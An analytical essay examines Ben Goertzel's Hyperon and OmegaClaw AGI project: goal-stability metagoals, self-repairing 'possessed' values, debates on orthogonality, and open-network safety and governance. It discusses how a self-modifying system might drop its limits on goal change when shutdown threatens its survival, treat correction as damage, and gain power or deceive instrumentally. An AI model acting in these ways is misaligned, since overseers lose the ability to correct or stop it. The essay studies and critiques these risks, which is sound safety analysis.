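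In the example, the starting number makes no difference to the result. If self-modification worked the same way, a kind system and a cruel one would end up with the same goals, whatever goals the developers had chosen. For a system to keep the values it was given, as Goertzel's case requires, there have to be several stable endpoints, and the system has to start near a good one. Goertzel's 2024 paper lists multiple endpoints among seven ways the argument could fail. In the debate, however, he describes something closer to this requirement when he says developers should start inside a basin of compassionate systems.

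Cruel systems could be just as stable in other basins. Goertzel told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate. He had also tried to show that a nasty one would become kind, but said he hadn't "quite managed to yet".

Several of the other failures on Goertzel's list would be hard to spot. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or gradually modify itself in ways that get around it. The measure D might leave out something important. For example, changing the goal "protect people from risk" to "protect people from all risk" is a tiny edit, but it could justify locking everyone indoors. Goertzel sketches his proofs rather than giving them in full, and says he isn't looking for absolute guarantees.

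He also proposes a looser metagoal that lets goals keep evolving as long as no single step is too large, and a hybrid that switches between the strict and loose versions. He suggests that a system using the hybrid could set both versions aside and "enter into more adventurous self-modification" if neither seemed compatible with its survival or growth. This is worrying because an order to shut down would threaten the system's survival, so the limits on goal change might lapse just as people were trying to correct the system.

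### Goals that grow back

The 2024 metagoals deal with changes that a system chooses to make. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026), extends the idea to damage that it merely suffers, such as forgetting or tampering. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the explicit statement of a goal. If a person somehow lost the part of the brain that said "be honest", he thinks, the goal would probably regrow from habits, memories and relationships. He distinguishes three ways in which an AI can have a goal:

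- A stored goal exists as an explicit statement, which is easy to read and easy to delete.
- A stable goal also survives the system's deliberate self-modifications, because the system avoids changes that would move it away from the goal.
- A possessed goal comes back after deletion, because the system's ordinary processes rebuild it and it regains control over behaviour.

In Hyperon, each important value would have its own region of the Atomspace. For honesty, the region might contain the goal itself, a memory of a user who stopped trusting the agent after a false report, and links from the goal to the part of the system that chooses actions. If the goal disappeared but the memory survived, a repair rule would derive the goal again. If the goal remained but its links were broken, another rule would reconnect them. A query would constantly count the missing and disconnected parts to measure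 how far the system was from holding the value securely. Repair would lower this number, and damage would raise it in proportion to its severity.

Goertzel argues that a system needs both repair and a checkpoint that vets deliberate changes. Repair is needed because the checkpoint doesn't stop unintended damage, which would slowly erode the value. The checkpoint is needed because a single large self-modification could make repair impossible, for example by destroying the memories used to restore the value.

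When changes, damage and repair all happen together, the outcome depends on which is faster. A simplified formula, which is not Goertzel's own, shows how:

```
d_next = r(d + c)
```

Here d is the distance from the intended goal, c is the distance added in each round by changes and damage, and r is the fraction that remains after repair. Suppose c is 0.2 and d starts at 0.

| r | Drift after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long-run level |
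|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 (no repair) | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | Grows without limit |

With r at 0.5, each round adds 0.2 to the existing 0.2 and repair then halves the total, so drift stays at 0.2. With r at 1, repair removes nothing and drift keeps growing, even though each step adds only 0.2 and looks harmless. Goertzel therefore wants the checkpoint to make this comparison before each change. It could approve a modification when the value was healthy and refuse the same one when the system was still recovering from earlier damage.

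More time for repair also allows bigger changes, an idea Goertzel credits mainly to an AI agent called Protomega. If repair halves the drift in a day, two days of repair leave a quarter of it. Each round of changes could then add 0.6 to the drift instead of 0.2, and drift would still settle at 0.2 after repair. But it would reach 0.8 rather than 0.4 just after each change, so the system would spend part of its time further from its values.

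The formula keeps r fixed, but in Hyperon repair would have to compete with other processes for attention. Goertzel points out that an attacker could starve the repair process without changing the goal, and says the system should guarantee repair a minimum of resources. Something then has to enforce that guarantee in a system that can rewrite its own rules, and that mechanism looks a lot like the locked component he dismissed in 2024.

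### Damage or correction?

Another weakness of the measure is that it counts only missing or disconnected parts, so a memory that someone had altered but left in place would look healthy. The OmegaClaw agent Max Botnick, whose self-audit Goertzel describes, had false beliefs of this kind about itself and did not detect them.

A commenter on Goertzel's post raised a more basic difficulty. The measure shows that a system has moved away from a goal, but it can't distinguish damage from a justified change of mind. A system that deeply possesses a value could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. Goertzel himself supplies an example. At 18 he thought he would never have children, because they would distract him from research, and he now has five. If he had possessed that goal firmly enough, he would have returned to it after changing his mind.

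Goertzel wants goals to be able to change through supervised, deliberate modification. But the checkpoint he describes only compares the size of a disruption with the system's capacity for repair, so someone still has to judge whether the new goal is better than the old one. If the developers got a value wrong at the start, possession would make their mistake harder to fix. Another commenter noted that repairing one value might damage others, in which case the system could never get back to its starting point.

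### The deletion experiments

The deletion test could turn some of this into an ordinary experiment. Goertzel proposes copying an agent into a sandbox, damaging a value in different ways, and timing the recovery. The results would show how much damage the value could recover from, and researchers could check them by predicting the effects of other kinds of damage. He wrote in July 2026 that the experiments "will be done soon". His August post on the OmegaHive plan gives no results from them, and none appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

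An experiment by another team shows why the return of the deleted words would not be enough. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself and its memory, then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour did not fully return to normal. The test covered only one family of models and a handful of tasks, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. Goertzel's definition requires a regrown goal to control behaviour again, so his testers would have to measure what the agent did as well as what it had stored.

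Testers would also have to rule out the LLM as the source of the recovery. OmegaClaw runs on commercial models already trained to be honest, so if testers deleted an honesty goal and it came back, the LLM might have written it again. A better test would use a goal that no LLM would suggest unprompted, such as always giving temperatures in kelvin. The testers could delete only the goal in one copy of the agent, and both the goal and the memories behind it in another. If the goal returned only in the first copy, the memories would be the source of the recovery.

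### Weakest when it matters most

The mathematical case for stable goals is stronger for superintelligence than for the systems that would come before it. Goertzel told Shapira that he had made more progress by assuming very rich resources. Before changing its code, a superintelligence might be able to simulate how the change would affect itself and the world. A system of roughly human intelligence couldn't do this nearly as well. Goertzel had not found a way to prove that an early AGI's goals would remain stable. He said that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world, which such a proof would need.

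Goertzel had been more hopeful in his 2024 paper, where he guessed that a human-level AGI would often find it fairly easy to work out how to keep its goals stable step by step. This matters because he considers the time between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. Systems would then be powerful, people would be competing to control them, and the best arguments for stable goals would not yet apply.

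Goertzel's team had already seen small failures of alignment by the time of the debate. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw agents sometimes completely misunderstood what a user wanted and did the wrong thing. Now and then, an agent disabled itself by rewriting its own code. The developers responded by having agents test changes on a clone first. A crash is easy to spot this way, but a slight shift in the clone's values might go unnoticed for weeks.

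The team had not yet added the goal system that includes compassion, so these failures are not evidence against the recipe. Goertzel expected the team to add it by the end of summer 2026, and planned to start studying how alignment worked in practice that autumn. He also considered the agents too weak to be dangerous, except by helping people do foolish things. But a compassionate goal would not have prevented the misunderstandings, because an agent with that goal can still be wrong about what would help.

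### Do LLMs only have goals in their prompts?

Goertzel says that most present-day AI systems would fail the deletion test. He says an LLM's goal is in its prompt, and the model could just as easily pursue the opposite goal if someone got around its guardrails. This is a fair description of a task such as "book me a flight", but it leaves out the values that developers train into the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model trained to be honest still tends to be honest if someone removes "be honest" from its prompt.

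Such training may not carry over fully to new situations. A model might be honest in ordinary conversation but less honest when a task rewards cheating, so its values would be inconsistent even though they didn't depend on a prompt. That inconsistency would give Goertzel a better argument than the one about prompts, but he would still have to show that values in an Atomspace carry over more widely.

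The values an LLM learns in training also fall short of what Goertzel means by possessing values. They survive the deletion of a prompt because they were never stored in it, and further training can change them. A fair comparison would damage an LLM's weights and a Hyperon agent's Atomspace and see which recovered. Goertzel's later post is also in some tension with his October 2025 post, where he cited training's influence on LLMs' behaviour as a hint that AI systems can learn values.

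### Can any mind have any goal?

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis was "very dishonest and misleading", though he accepts that, in principle, some extremely intelligent system could have terrible goals. He doubts that this matters, because people will build a mind out of their own culture and goals rather than pick one at random. He thinks only the combinations of intelligence and goals likely to result from that process should concern anyone.

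Shapira agreed that the important question is what people will build. Goertzel then said he would put compassion explicitly into the goal system. Shapira called this a good statement of the alignment problem, but hard to do. By this point they were disagreeing more about engineering than about orthogonality. Goertzel thinks the harder problem is getting people to spend money on doing good rather than profit or national security.

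Goertzel argues that intelligence and kindness tend to go together. He writes that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But evolution could have given mammals compassion because they care for their young, in which case an AI would not gain it just by being intelligent. In 2012 Goertzel relied more on intuition, saying in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos.

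On the forum LessWrong, one reader of that dialogue complained that Goertzel's idea of intelligence already included being friendly. Another thought that LessWrong's own writers tended to assume, without properly arguing for it, that an AGI would behave like a program rather than a person.

An AI might do harm while pursuing harmless goals. One commenter in the frontpage thread argued that a system would lie, hide things and gather power only if developers deliberately trained it to. Others replied that these behaviors are useful for almost any goal that people might resist. One of them gave the example of a shepherd who kills wolves to protect a flock, without any separate desire to kill them.

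In the debate, Shapira made a similar point by comparing the world to a single game board, on which one player's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this "childish and irrelevant", and said that a superintelligence would probably not care about accumulating resources or winning. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, but hasn't spent his life doing that. This comparison depends on his fondness for his daughter, and he and Shapira were arguing about whether a superintelligence would be fond of people.

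### Does "everyone dies" apply to Hyperon?

Goertzel has been having this argument since at least 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind to suggest that it stop trying to build AGI, or at least think much harder about safety. Goertzel later became head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", and he says his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares makes largely the same case. He objects that they jump from the claim that AGI might kill everyone to the claim that it almost certainly will.

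That is a reasonable complaint about their confidence, but it doesn't make Hyperon safe. Goertzel also accuses the two of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but a commenter on his post pointed out that their book only makes claims about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current methods. The commenter took this to mean neural networks that developers grow through training rather than design by hand.

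Goertzel could use this limit in his favor, since he also rejects LLMs as a route to AGI and wants Hyperon to have goals that people can write and inspect. OmegaClaw, however, gets much of its ability from the kind of LLM that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Even the planned system would use neural networks and learn most of what it knows for itself. Its developers would write "compassion" into the goal system, but the AGI would learn much of the word's meaning from its upbringing, so that part of its values would be grown too.

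## Can Hyperon reach AGI, and would an open network make it safer?

Goertzel's case for an open network depends on his case for Hyperon. He thinks an AGI that runs across many people's computers, with no central owner, is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one inside a company or a government. The network helps only if something like Hyperon reaches AGI on ordinary hardware. If a rival builds AGI first with an LLM in a giant data centre, the network changes little. If Hyperon also needs a giant data centre, whoever owns it will have much of the control that Goertzel wants to spread out.

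### What Goertzel thinks LLMs lack

In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel listed several weaknesses of LLMs. They are bad at connecting their reasoning to observed reality, which is partly why they make things up. They remember past events poorly, lose track during long tasks and stop learning once training ends. They also lack creativity, in his view, because they only recombine their training data "in a shallow way". Hyperon's planned remedies are PLN for grounding, the Atomspace for memory, predictive coding for continual learning and evolutionary program learning for creativity.

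Goertzel dismissed ChatGPT in a January 2023 post, and in an October 2024 post he used a simple Python exercise to dismiss OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, so neither post is evidence about current ones.

Goertzel accepts that companies have already patched some of the gaps. A mathematical agent, for example, can pair an LLM with a proof checker, which supplies the grounding. He also points to the leaked code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which surrounds the model with some 600,000 lines of what he calls "neural-symbolic hackery". He takes this as a sign that scale alone isn't enough. The code is fair evidence for that, but it also shows that Anthropic can build hybrids without Hyperon.

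Goertzel is right that memory matters a great deal, but when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested with better memory, the improvement came from software around the model. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two set-ups at the same reasoning level. Astra scored 54.8 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent, at less than half the cost, when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

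Continual learning is harder. If developers keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They therefore freeze the weights before release. Goertzel and others see this as a serious limit. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called it a "huge huge problem", and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

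### Predictive coding

Goertzel blames many of these limits on backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. After the network produces an output, the software measures the error and works back through every layer to calculate how each weight should change. Predictive coding is an alternative in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each weight changes according to the prediction error between the layers it connects.

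Consider a tiny network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. The weight w₁ connects x to h, and w₂ connects h to y. Both weights start at 1. If x is 1 and the correct output is 3, the network's first guess is 1, which is too low by 2. Predictive coding holds x at 1 and y at 3, and adjusts h to minimise the local errors:

```
E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²
```

The minimum is at h = 2, where the original error of 2 is split evenly, with an error of 1 on each connection. Each weight then changes by its own error times the activity coming into it times a learning rate, say 0.1. So w₁ rises by 0.1 and w₂ by 0.2, and the new guess is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, which is closer to 3. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) covers these two steps, inference and then learning.

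Since the weight changes are local, Goertzel expects large networks of ordinary computers to be able to share the training. But the first step takes many rounds in a real network. The sample program for *FabricPC*, SingularityNET's predictive coding library, uses 20. If neighbouring layers sat on different home computers and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, 20 rounds would take a second before any weight changed. TrueAGI's readme for an earlier version of *FabricPC* says predictive coding is "currently slower than backprop on standard hardware".

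The results so far are encouraging but small in scale. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), standard predictive coding did badly in deeper networks, but a combination of fixes matched backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced image-recognition test with 200 categories. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports competitive results with more than 100 layers on simple tasks, but describes large datasets as the main challenge, with LLMs harder still. FabricPC's advertised accuracy is over 98 per cent on MNIST, a small handwritten-digit test.

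Goertzel's *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a possible core for Hyperon that would learn from rewards without backpropagation. For OmegaClaw, though, he plans to start with a pretrained LLM and use predictive coding for the later reinforcement learning, so that the weights can keep changing as the agent works. This might solve the continual learning problem, but the original LLM would still be trained in a large data centre.

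### Are LLMs only recombining old ideas?

More recent work in mathematics challenges Goertzel's remark about creativity, which he made in the first half of 2026. By September, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said an internal model generated the proof. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

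If the proof is sound, it is hard to describe as shallow recombination. Goertzel could credit the software around the model, but a proof checker only rejects bad ideas, so something else must have produced the good one.

Even a sound proof would not settle the wider question. To pass the Lovelace Test, one of the tests of general intelligence that the society lists, a system must originate something its designers can't account for. Nobody had run this test on OpenAI's latest public model. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, because a model can check whether an idea works, whereas in open-ended research someone also has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Evolutionary learning in Hyperon would face the same problem, since MOSES needs a score to decide which programs to keep.

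### Has anyone already built AGI?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society replies that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Goertzel chairs the society and is building a rival system, so he has a stake in whether AGI has already arrived.

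The assessment does credit Astra with 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. But several of the proposed tests of general intelligence had not been run on Astra. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test.

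The society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. OpenAI credits the proposed Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and says it then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. The society therefore does not count the discovery as Astra's. By the same rule, what an LLM does inside OmegaClaw is not evidence for Hyperon.

### Hyperon's record

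On the AGI mailing list in May 2024, Matt Mahoney described OpenCog as a hand-coded language parser, a toy vision system and a store of knowledge that its developers never managed to join. He allowed that Hyperon might do better, but suspected that LLMs would make it irrelevant. Rob Freeman thought OpenCog's developers had wasted a decade trying to learn a formal grammar, while LLMs succeeded by predicting words. He attributed Goertzel's attachment to symbols to sunk costs. But Freeman disagreed with Mahoney about LLMs. He considered them another dead end, and thought a network like Hyperon's might be a better starting point if Goertzel gave up on symbols.

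Goertzel answers the first complaint by saying that the older systems lacked scalable infrastructure. He told Shapira that, after three years, Hyperon's infrastructure now basically works, and that his team is moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He wants to use LLMs as a "knowledge oracle" inside a larger system. This partly answers Freeman, since it adds neural networks without giving up the symbols. Dropping a favourite symbolic mechanism after it failed a test would answer him better, and the OmegaHive plan allows for that.

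His forecasts have changed too. Around 2007 he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira said this was a decade early, Goertzel replied that the species hadn't tried. Shapira, who had expected AGI around 2050 until a few years ago, gave him credit for that reply. But a forecast with such a condition is hard to prove wrong. In January 2026 Goertzel's best guess was 2027–28, according to Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*. In the debate he endorsed 2029, give or take a few years. His most urgent forecast is in a recruitment post, where he tells potential staff and investors about a "twelve-to-eighteen-month window" for deploying the first human-level AGI.

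Goertzel's posts give no benchmark score for Hyperon or OmegaClaw. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw's advantages don't necessarily show up on benchmarks yet, and that ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it came out either. In August, he set a stricter standard, under which gains should hold up on unfamiliar versions of a test, comparisons should show that the new mechanism caused them, and "one impressive demonstration" isn't enough. By that standard, his conversation with Max Botnick isn't evidence of progress towards AGI.

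He also wants to test mechanisms in combination. Three mechanisms have eight possible combinations, from none to all three, but twenty have more than a million, so his team will have to guess which ones to try.

### The argument about catastrophe

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel sets a deliberately low target. An AGI doesn't have to share every human value, but it must never destroy, enslave or torment people. He thinks seven factors determine which kind of AGI is most likely to meet it:

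- Chokepoint: does AGI need huge data centres that governments can find?
- Observability: can people see what it is doing?
- Takeoff: does it improve gradually or suddenly?
- Forkability: can someone split off a copy and misuse it?
- Lead-scaling: does the shared network stay ahead of breakaway copies?
- Offence–defence: does AI help attackers more than defenders?
- Stewardship: are the people in charge well-meaning and competent?

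Goertzel argues that Hyperon on ASI Chain, his organisations' planned blockchain, does well on all seven. His case relies most on the chokepoint, forkability and stewardship.

### Data centres and the power to pause

Goertzel wrote the post partly in reply to Anthropic, which wanted to keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. In a pause, labs in several countries would stop together and check that the others had stopped, which is feasible only if inspectors can find the computers. Goertzel says Hyperon can run on scattered, ordinary machines, so the pause "was never enforceable here in the first place".

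But his own project would help bring that situation about. As long as the most capable AI needs large data centres, governments can inspect them and, if necessary, switch them off. Governments would lose that option if software could do the same work on phones and laptops, and they could not easily get it back if they later wanted a pause.

Goertzel thinks the option to pause is worth little anyway. Anthropic concedes that arms-control agreements took decades and that "we don't have that long". A pause would also mean asking poorer countries to give up a technology that was making them richer. These are serious obstacles, but even a weak means of enforcement could gain time in an emergency. Goertzel also has an interest in avoiding a pause. When Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would speed up or slow down everyone's research, he chose to speed it up because he expects to reach AGI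 before the big companies do.

Goertzel also hasn't shown that the chokepoint is gone. Predictive coding hasn't produced anything close to an LLM, OmegaClaw runs on other companies' models, and he told Shapira that his project needs "a lot more compute", including server farms.

### Can someone steal a copy?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight LLM can train away its safety behaviour and run it on their own. Hyperon's code is also open, but Goertzel says a stand-alone copy would fall behind because it would lack the network's constantly updated shared knowledge, its other agents and the reputations its members had built up.

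He concedes three weaknesses in his case:

- An attacker might need an advantage in only one area. An AGI a tenth as intelligent as the whole network might be enough to design a devastating bioweapon.
- A state could rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere.
- A small group could capture the network's governance.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes what he calls cryptographic laterality as a technical answer to the first two. It protects inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses the next step. He considers inference control the hardest part of logic-based AI and expects Hyperon to learn it from experience in many subjects. The network would use secret sharing to divide the controller among many machines, so that the whole controller is never in one place. The machines would run it through multiparty computation, which lets them calculate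 a result together without revealing their inputs.

For example, suppose three machines hold the secret number 7 as the shares 4, 9 and 4. The secret is the last digit of their sum, 17. Two of the machines together can't tell what it is, because the third share could be any digit. Now suppose they hold a second secret, 5, as 8, 3 and 4. Each machine adds its own two shares and keeps the last digit, which gives 2, 2 and 8. Those add up to 12, so the answer is 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. The machines have added the secrets without any of them seeing either one.

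In Goertzel's version, the machines would reveal only the next action, such as fetching a premise, merging two conclusions or refusing the task. A routine question would need no special approval. A dangerous one might need trusted machines from biology, chemistry, security and ethics, plus a governance vote. Most reasoning would stay outside the encryption, which is slow. The aim is:

```
Fork(W) < θ_cat < Cap(W)
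```

Cap(W) is what the whole network can do, Fork(W) is what a thief with a given budget could extract or rebuild, and θ_cat is the level of capability at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose Cap(W) is 100 and Fork(W) is 20. The thief's system could cause a catastrophe if θ_cat is 10, as in the bioweapon case, but not if it is 50. The encryption can lower Fork(W), but it can't raise θ_cat.

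Goertzel acknowledges other limits. An attacker could watch the network's answers and train an imitation, or use fake identities to supply the required votes. Authorised members could ask for something terrible. One careless debugging log could expose the controller. The protection would also be weakest early on, before the network had built up much protected experience, and this period could overlap with the dangerous one just after the first human-level AGI.

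The proposal also conflicts with Goertzel's argument for readability. If nobody can read the whole controller, auditors can't fully inspect the part of the system that decides which thoughts to pursue. Goertzel includes audit records and cryptographic proofs that disclose selected facts. These could show that the network followed its rules, but not necessarily what the controller had learned to prefer.

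### Who would govern it?

Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own power, while a network serves some mixture of its participants. But those participants would mainly be people who own tokens, run machines or buy services. People in places such as the Central African Republic would probably have little say, though Goertzel worries about what happens to them between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

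Money could also buy influence. On the day of the debate, the alliance's ASI tokens were worth $541 million in total. If votes were proportional to tokens, a majority would cost about $271 million at that price. Buying that many tokens would raise the price, but a government or a large company could still afford it. Goertzel wants to prevent this with votes weighted by reputation, wide participation and constitutional limits on what the majority can do. Someone would have to decide how members earn reputation and who can change the constitution. He calls capture of the network a "live, unsolved engineering problem".

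Much of this is still a plan. Goertzel told Shapira that ASI Chain would launch around the end of 2026 and that programs on the blockchain would be written in MeTTa. Working governance would have to follow quickly if his forecasts for AGI are right.

### Rival superintelligences

Shapira asked what would happen once many groups had superhuman AI, and how their power would stay in balance. Goertzel expects the systems to merge into a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society. They could exchange parts of their minds directly, and he thinks they would solve more problems by cooperating than by fighting.

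That may be true, but AIs could cooperate efficiently with one another and still leave people out. Shapira suggested that combining selfish AIs in a mindplex might not help much. Goertzel agreed, and said he was counting on the individual systems to care about humans and other sentient beings. His answer therefore depends on good values surviving self-modification, and he hasn't proved that they would in early AGI. He also accepted that a mindplex could be malevolent.

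Goertzel worries more about the stage before superintelligence than about superintelligence itself. He asks whether it would be better at that stage for many groups around the world to have human-level AGI, or for Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each to control their own. He doesn't expect a benevolent world government to take charge in time. Many people would share his distrust of the three leaders, but an open network would not stop those leaders from building their own systems, and they could study its published code.
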